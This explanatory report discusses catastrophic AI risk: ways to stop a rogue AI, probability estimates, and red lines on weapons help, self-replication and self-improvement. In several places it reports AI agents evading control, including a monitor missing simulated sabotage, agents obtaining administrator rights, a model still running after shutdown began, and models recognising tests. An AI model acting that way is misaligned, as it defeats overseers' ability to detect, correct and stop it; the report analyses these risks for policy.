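Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable way to stop a rogue AI. He rates specialised AI as more likely to work than the other options, though highly speculative. Its main advantage is that defenders could give it whole data centres, while a rogue system might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. An electromagnetic pulse might destroy a rogue system's hardware. An internet shutdown would at best slow the system while people found another way to remove it. He argues that preventing such a crisis is imperative and that governments should plan for one together in advance.

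His findings support the argument that the harm could be irreversible, but only in the extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would do far less damage and might work if people acted early. He also considered only what one country could do at short notice. Several countries with a prepared plan would have more options. The study is therefore stronger evidence for preventing a rogue system from spreading than for the claim that people could never stop one.

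### Switches, alarms and attribution

Companies are trying to stop dangerous agents much earlier. Advanced systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down by switching off a single machine, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). At OpenAI, an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent's reasoning looks dangerous, and staff must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for anything from a single request to a whole company account.

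These measures depend on noticing the problem. Anthropic's report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of the company's monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The result shows that a shutdown mechanism can fail even when the switch works, if nobody notices that it is needed. It does not show how often the company would miss real sabotage, since the attacks were meant to be hard to detect and the model is no longer current.

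A switch also stops only the agents whose resources its owner controls. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building the control into AI chips, which would stop working without a valid licence. This could also stop a stolen or published model if it ran on such chips. Countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to include the mechanism in every such chip, and engineers would have to protect it against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. Chips already in use would lack the mechanism unless someone replaced or modified them.

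Governments would also need to know whose AI they were dealing with. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need because it would affect how other countries responded. A government that mistook a rogue agent's attack for a foreign government's might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

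### Making recovery possible

Gruetzemacher's paper is more hopeful about recovery than Vermeer's. The two papers draw on the same body of research, and Gruetzemacher was one of Vermeer's peer reviewers. He argues that people need safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligent system cannot get around, and that they do not need to outsmart it. For example, robots might need regular authorisation from computers under human control, and large power plants might have shutdown controls that no one could override remotely. Such measures would make recovery possible in some situations where it would otherwise be impossible, though the losses would still be extreme.

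For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. If a circuit-breaker failed, the systems should disconnect by default. Against a system that actively resists, he recommends measures that officials authorise in stages and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. These range from isolating a single data centre to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

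Officials might hesitate over such orders until it was too late, and an AI system might expect them to. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare for their own emergency measures by securing food, medicine and backup power. These preparations would also help after a pandemic or an ordinary blackout, so they are worth making even if no AI system escapes. He also warns that recovery must preserve accountable government. If leaders kept the sweeping powers they took to stop an AI system, the loss of accountable government would be permanent too.

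The framework has large gaps, most of which Gruetzemacher acknowledges. He sets aside how people would detect an incident and verify what was happening, and he does not work out how countries would act together. Nobody has tested the safeguards against a system more capable than their designers. Such a system might persuade an authorised person to open a lock it could not break.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become more resilient and keep its long-term options open without restricting the pace of AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for defences that could stop a superintelligent system when it tries to do harm. These defences would also protect against a hostile state or someone misusing an open-weight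 model, whereas careful training by one company would not.

In the deployment example, if preparation reduced the possible loss from 100 to below 25, there would be no reason to wait. But food reserves, replacement grid equipment and secure chips would take years to put in place, while a company can release a model in a day. Until then, a developer that counts on recovery is relying on protections that others have not yet built.

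## How likely these catastrophes are

Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of millions of past crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. That is only weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 50% in each year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, there would have been about a 6% chance of getting through the first four years without one. AI also changes so quickly that the record of old systems is a poor guide to new ones. And no historical record that people can read could include human extinction, because nobody would be left to read it.

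Researchers rely on judgement to estimate these risks. They survey experts, run tournaments that reward good forecasts, or break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey is by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies in late 2023. One version of the main question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

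Only 15% of the people AI Impacts invited took part, so critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. However, these respondents are not experts on the question, which is a reason to give the number less weight. AI Impacts regards the answers as rough estimates.

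### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

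The format of the question matters even more for people who rarely deal with small probabilities. In a survey of the American public by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference, when the question asked for odds and gave examples of unlikely events.

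The result can also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard University, using a question similar to the AI Impacts one. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. They had chosen to attend an event about this risk, and the question asked them to assume that AI development continued unimpeded.

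Some surveys seem to contradict each other because they asked different questions. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, reports that existential threats were not the main concern of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed by University College London. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. In an American poll from September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Some respondents may take "moderate" to mean 1% and others 30%.

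### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more careful answers. It had 169 experts and superforecasters write forecasts, explain them and debate them in teams. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 cannot be scored until then, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

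The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI that killed more than 10% of people within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The makeup of the two groups may explain part of it, since about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement treats AI risk as a priority.

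By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to think the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were too low, because their median estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when the organisers asked them to suppose that AI would match human abilities or transform the economy by 2070.

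The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither group changed its forecast much. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, when the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or in people's wellbeing. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI will become powerful enough to do such harm.

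### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. Someone who considered the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk at 6%.

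The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

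Even the organisers can misread such results. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030. That figure was the experts' average answer when asked what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments took no additional precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

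"Catastrophic" had a far lower threshold here of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The experts may still have been too pessimistic. They gave each of the other six risks more than a 5% chance, so if all 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 89%. The risks overlap heavily, which lowers that figure, but people who rate many dangers one at a time may not notice what their answers imply together. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

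| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
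| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The models learned from much the same text, including published surveys, so their answers are not independent. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that experts agree.

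### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, estimates the chance that misaligned AI will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It breaks the scenario into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its strategic situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
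| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
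| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In a 2021 draft, Carlsmith estimated this total at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes in the individual probabilities are enough to raise the total that much. If each of the first five were ten percentage points higher, the total would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%.

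The method's main advantage is that it shows where people disagree. Reviewers of the draft gave their own probabilities for the same steps. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at an overall probability below one in a million, and the AI researcher Nate Soares at one above 75%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a risk look too small. People often hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. Six steps that each deserve 95% give a total of 74%, but a cautious person who writes 80% for each gets 26%. People also forget to update the probability of each step on the earlier steps having happened. If AI proved capable of a trillion dollars' worth of damage despite its developers' efforts, that would be evidence that it was hard to control, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster, and Carlsmith's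 leaves out misuse.

It can also make a risk look too large. Someone who avoids very small numbers might write 10% for each of two steps that should be 1%, which makes the total 100 times too high. Leaving out a step also inflates the total. If the chain needs another event with a 50% chance, such as governments failing to act on a clear warning, the true total is half as large.

### Hinton, Bengio and the warnings from inside companies

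*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates that range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It puts Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, whereas *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% for Hinton. Both of Hinton's figures are accurate. He has said that his own view is above 50%, but that he lowers it because other experts he respects are less worried.

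Hinton's main reason is that less intelligent beings hardly ever control more intelligent ones. He adds that digital systems can share what they learn almost instantly, which people cannot do. Bengio stresses that nobody knows how to build highly capable agents that reliably do what people want, while competition pushes companies to build them anyway. Bengio's 20% estimate, made in 2023 and quoted by Scher and colleagues, was for AI turning out "catastrophic", which is vaguer than extinction.

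In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several responses. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

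These people know unreleased systems better than outsiders do, so their alarm deserves some weight. But they may not be representative, because they chose to speak out after a widely shared resignation, and people who work together influence one another. Knowing the technology well also doesn't help them judge how governments and armies would respond to a rogue system.

### LeCun and the engineering argument

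LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks today's language models are the wrong basis for human-level AI because they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that humans have this desire because they evolved as a social species. He thinks engineers will make AI safe by building guardrails into its objectives, through gradual improvements like those that made jet engines safe.

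The first argument has become much weaker. In 2026, agents planned and carried out network break-ins lasting many hours, and AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The argument about evolution is sound, but it doesn't address the claim that a system might seek power because power is useful for its task. The comparison with jet engines is LeCun's strongest point, but it depends on early failures being survivable, so that engineers can learn from them.

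### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are sceptics of another kind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slower. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

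If they are right, there will be more time to notice problems and respond. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Their argument applies best to harms that require wide adoption of AI, such as gradual disempowerment. It is weaker for a cyberattack or an escaped agent, because either could happen before institutions adapt, though better defences would help against those too.

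Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and, unlike with asteroids, no tested theory to calculate from, so their estimates are only personal opinion. This is a fair description of the evidence, but a government that ignores the estimates still has to act on some view of the risk. AI Impacts defends its survey on these grounds, adding that the guesses of many informed people may be better than those of whoever is in charge.

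### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad questions both the size of the risk and what would follow from it. He argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion would require extraordinary growth to continue for a long time, even though ideas usually get harder to find and physical limits constrain growth. He thinks its proponents have not produced strong enough evidence for such a claim. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed provides some of that evidence, but a doubling is much smaller than the acceleration an intelligence explosion would involve.

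He also objects to the enormous value that some philosophers place on preventing extinction. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk is 1% per century, removing all of this century's risk would raise the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. So a high estimate of the risk does not make reducing it astronomically valuable, because if the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity's future is likely to be short anyway.

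The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. If humanity had to get through only one dangerous century and would then be safe for a million years, this century's risk would matter enormously. Many people who worry about AI believe something like this, and Thorstad replies that they need to defend that belief. His objection does not affect the simpler argument that a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now.

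### Whether talk of catastrophe serves the companies

Critics often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, distract from present harms and encourage rules that only large firms can afford to follow. When American companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China described the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

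AI companies have an interest in exaggerating the danger, so their statements alone should not persuade anyone. But that interest does not explain why academics worry too, or why some people gave up their jobs to speak, as Hinton did at Google. AI Impacts found a median risk estimate of at least 5% among researchers in universities as well as in industry. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that executives tone down their fears in public. Companies also have a reason to play the danger down, since frightened voters may demand restrictions.

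### Deciding despite the disagreement

Waiting for experts to agree is unlikely to work. In the study of 22 people who disagreed, answering one of the best short-term questions the researchers identified was expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about one point. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes a similar problem for governments, which need evidence to act but may not have clear evidence until it is too late. The panel gave no probability in its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, and in July Bengio said only that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). Nobody could guarantee that of any powerful technology, so his statement is little help in estimating how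 large the risk is.

Averaging the estimates does not resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. The ordinary average is right for someone who wants to know the expected loss and thinks each side is equally likely to be correct, but few people would accept that the sides are equally credible without an argument.

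A decision-maker can instead ask which precautions would be worthwhile on both estimates. Suppose an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and spread each side's risk evenly over the years to 2100. The sceptics' 0.12% is then equivalent to about 120,000 deaths a year, and the concerned group's 20% to about 20 million. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save the equivalent of 12,000 lives a year on the first estimate and 2 million on the second. Both sides should support the measure if it caused harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year, but only the concerned group should if the harm were equivalent to 600,000, perhaps because it delayed a medical breakthrough.

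The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security specialists, supported by the Future of Life Institute. Most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

The least reliable number in such a calculation is the reduction in risk. Even a precaution that costs very little is a waste if it does not work, and a forecast of catastrophe does not show whether a particular prohibition would prevent one.

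## Whether a red line could stop each scenario

A red line can stop a scenario only if somebody can observe a precursor early enough to act. That is possible in some of the scenarios, but in others the precursor is secret or looks the same as ordinary work.

### What each line would forbid

| Scenario | What a red line could forbid | Who could observe a breach | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
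| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Releasing a model that gives significant uplift, unless its safeguards withstand testing | The developer, government testers, outside evaluators | Models already published; trained insiders with approved access; secret state programmes |
| Cyberattack on essential services | Releasing an agent that can break into well-defended networks, with no control over who uses it | The same testers; victims, but only afterwards | Attack tools already in circulation; state hackers with their own models |
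| Delegated nuclear decisions | Giving an AI system the authority to launch | Hardly anyone outside the country's own military | A leader who orders a strike because of faulty AI analysis |
| Self-replication | Running a model that could copy its weights to outside computers, without barriers to stop it | The developer, cloud companies | People who steal or publish the weights |
| Self-improvement | Training a successor without human approval of the important steps | The company's staff, evaluators with similar access | Approval that has become a formality |
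| Systems that cannot be shut down | Running agents without a shutdown procedure that has passed a drill | Auditors who watch the drill | Trouble that nobody notices; copies elsewhere |
| Gradual dependence | Removing manual control from an essential service | The regulator of that service | Dependence that grows through millions of lawful decisions |

Weapons assistance is one of the better candidates for a red line because a developer can test a model before releasing it, but choosing the test is difficult. Models overtook the average virologist on written questions some time ago, yet the novices in Active Site's trial were no more likely to finish the core tasks with a model's help. A red line at the average virologist's score would have stopped models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. A laboratory trial measures more directly how much a model helps, but developers had released newer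 models by the time Active Site's results appeared.

A ban on AI models that can hack would also stop work that protects essential services. Software makers used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws before attackers could find them, and they would have lost that help if governments had banned such models in April 2026. Forbidding uncontrolled release makes more sense, because a developer could still give the model to approved defenders first. That red line would not have stopped the criminals who combined ARTEX with cheap open-weight models, unless it had also covered publishing those models.

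The nuclear red line is the easiest to state and requires governments to give up little, but no rival can inspect another country's command system. Even with the red line in place, a human could still order a strike after a false warning.

Models may already have crossed a red line on the ability to self-replicate, because they have completed many of the stages separately. A red line on moving a model's weights would be easier to enforce. If the weights take up a terabyte and the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold them, copying them out would take 100 days, which gives staff time to notice. But an agent with administrator rights, like those OpenAI's agents obtained in July, might be able to remove the limit.

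Self-improvement has the least distinct precursor. AI already does much of the work of AI research, and a person can approve every step without understanding it. Amodei's proposed wait between training a model and using it for research would be easier to check than a ban on self-improvement, because the training and the first research use both have dates.

A rule on shutdown could require a company to stop every copy of a model within a day, and auditors could observe a drill. OpenAI would have missed that deadline in July 2026, when it found one version still running ten days after it began stopping its tests. But a successful drill only shows that staff can stop agents when told to, and in June OpenAI's staff did not realise that they should.

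Red lines are least suited to preventing gradual dependence on AI. A regulator could forbid a power company from closing its manual control room and require staff to practise using it. That would protect one service, but people would go on handing over to AI other decisions that no rule covered. The measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as taxing AI revenue, are ordinary regulation rather than red lines.

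### Outcomes, uses, behaviours and capabilities

Most of these lines could take several forms. For an attack on a water company, lawmakers could choose among four.

| What the rule forbids | Example | When someone can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | No AI system may cut off a water supply | After the harm | Too late if the harm is irreversible |
| A use | Nobody may use AI to attack a water company | During the attack or afterwards | Attackers hide, and many are abroad |
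| A behaviour | A model must refuse to attack a water company | Before release | People can remove the refusal from a published model |
| A capability | Nobody may release a model that is able to break into a water company | Before release | The company may need such a model to test its own defences |

The Global Call's organisers divide their examples into uses and behaviours, but some of the behaviours are capabilities. Their self-replication example would prohibit systems that can copy themselves, whether or not they ever do. A model that could copy itself but reliably refused to would violate this ban, though it would comply with a ban on the behaviour alone. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because their users can train the refusal away.

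Bans on outcomes are still useful, because a company that must pay for the damage its models do has a reason to prevent it. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration recognised a need to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, according to the text from the Government of the Netherlands. The threat of liability is weakest for the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and the courts might not hear the case after a successful coup.

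### Where to place the line

An earlier red line stops more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which five are dangerous. A line at a low test score stops all five and 40 harmless models. A line at a higher score stops three of the dangerous models and four harmless ones. The lower line therefore stops two more dangerous models but also 36 more harmless ones, so it is better than the higher one only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 18 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

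This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a dangerous model does not necessarily cause a catastrophe. If, to use invented figures, each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, and blocking a harmless model costs its would-be users $100 million, the early line is worth drawing only if the catastrophe would cost more than $1.8 trillion. Under those assumptions, the line makes sense for biology, since a severe pandemic would cost more than that, but not for hacking, since a cyberattack the size of NotPetya would cost about $10 billion.

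The early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice would avoid part of this problem, because a low score would lead only to closer examination. Developers of the 40 harmless models would lose some time instead of the whole product. This works only if the closer examination is much better than the first test at telling harmless models from dangerous ones, which is harder when models recognise that they are being tested.

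### Why AI researchers disagree about red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers, who disagreed about whether red lines on automated AI research were a good idea. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments", which is looser than a prohibition. They also asked some participants about the first of the Beijing scientists' red lines.

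One former researcher at a frontier company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule ignores context, but its meaning is clear to everyone, and it is harder to argue around than an official's judgement. Even the supporters saw problems in applying such a rule.

A forecasting researcher explained that the line is hard to specify because the more concrete it is, the less it has to do with the danger. A benchmark threshold is easy to check, but a model could exceed it harmlessly, or become dangerous in a way the benchmark does not measure. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but does not specify anything an inspector could measure.

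OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 sets one of the more precise limits on AI-driven progress. If AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months, the company commits to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether progress is five times as fast depends on the measure, and recent estimates of the speedup range from about twofold for Anthropic's models to sevenfold for the prediction errors of OpenAI's. Neither estimate measures quite what the policy describes, so OpenAI has considerable freedom to decide whether it has reached its limit.

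Interviewees also doubted that anyone could enforce a line. One researcher at a frontier company thought getting people to verify that they were following the rules would be "a nightmare". Almost any software improvement could count as AI improving itself. Some interviewees thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

Timing is also difficult, because a red line blocks useful work if it comes too early and is pointless if it comes too late. One frontier researcher expected that any threshold chosen in 2025 would look silly in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening. Another considered a 40-hour task an important milestone and guessed that it was five doublings away. At the current rate, the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 would reach 40 hours in about two months, so diplomats would struggle to negotiate a threshold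 before models had passed it.

Almost all the participants favoured greater transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and more information for outsiders about the systems that companies use internally. A government would need this information to enforce a red line anyway. But reports do not stop anything unless the people who receive them have the power to act.

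These conversations took place before the Hugging Face break-in and before METR had measured any acceleration at Anthropic, so some participants may have since changed their minds, as Amodei did. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to help classify participants' positions from the transcripts, so their results are better evidence of the reasons people gave than of how many held each view.

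### How twenty middle powers' rules compare

If many countries already had similar prohibitions, negotiators could turn them into a treaty. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for shared prohibitions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. The twenty jurisdictions include the European Union, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. None of them has a company that develops frontier models.

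Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions and concluded that these largely could not provide the content for an agreement. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. No prohibition states the level of capability at which it takes effect.

Loss of control gets more attention, but the rules have little in common:

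- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive humans.
- The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code of practice commits companies not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable.

Countries would also have trouble noticing a breach. About 56% of the prohibitions do not specify how breaches would be detected. Most of the others either leave the organisation to monitor itself or do not make clear who should monitor it. Only about eight of the 127 assign monitoring to a separate body. The strictest rules lack a means of detection more often: 27 of the 39 absolute bans have none, often because they appear in criminal laws or ethics charters that rely on somebody complaining.

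The countries have acted most where they already had suitable laws, such as those on child protection, elections and privacy. Fewer than half of the prohibitions fall within the six areas of concern from the Global Call's workshops. The largest group of binding bans is in the EU's AI Act and covers practices such as collecting facial images in bulk, which falls outside all six areas.

These counts overstate the gap, because Schwab and colleagues left out military and national security rules and counted general laws only if the text explicitly extended to AI. Making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company is a crime in most countries, whatever tools the culprit uses. But those laws punish attackers and do not require developers to test or withhold a model, as most of the proposed red lines would, so that part of the gap is real. One of the researchers belongs to The Future Society,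 which helped launch the Global Call, but the finding does not flatter the campaign, since it suggests that governments have little to build on before the campaign's deadline at the end of 2026.

### What earlier treaties prevented

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of AI red lines partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. These treaties have a mixed record, as does the main nuclear treaty.

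| Treaty | How members check one another | What happened afterwards | What it failed to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | International inspectors account for nuclear material | Nine states have nuclear weapons; in 1963 John F. Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | Iraq's secret programme, found in 1991; North Korea's bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspectors | No state openly claims a right to such weapons | The vast Soviet programme |
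| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The OPCW inspects declared sites and chemical plants | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023 | Sarin attacks by Syria after it joined in 2013; the Salisbury poisoning of 2018 |

Comparing the biological and chemical weapons treaties suggests that inspection matters. The Soviet Union signed the biological treaty, which had no inspections, and secretly built an enormous arsenal. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors watched stockpiles being destroyed. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, because generals had also found chemical weapons less useful than they had hoped and so had less reason to cheat.

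To deal with vagueness, AI negotiators could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans all toxic chemicals except in types and quantities that fit permitted purposes, and lists particular substances for inspectors to track. After the Salisbury attack, members added the family of nerve agents involved to the lists without renegotiating the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad ban with a technical list of tests and scores that experts update.

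The nuclear treaty relies on plutonium being scarce, detectable and hard to make. Inspectors treat eight kilograms of it as roughly enough for a bomb. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them, but a trained model can be copied in hours. The nuclear treaty was also drafted and backed by both superpowers.

Prohibitions can weaken when countries feel threatened. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. More than 160 other countries did, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland, which joined Norway in leading the September call for control of AI, had once accepted that no circumstances justified using these mines. A government that thought it was losing an AI race might reconsider a red line in the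 same way.

### Whether the terms are too vague

The Global Call asks for red lines without saying where to draw them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, one of the organisations behind the call, says this was deliberate. He believed that including a particular line would probably have ended the project. Even the core team was unsure about the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He thinks the exact text has to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation.

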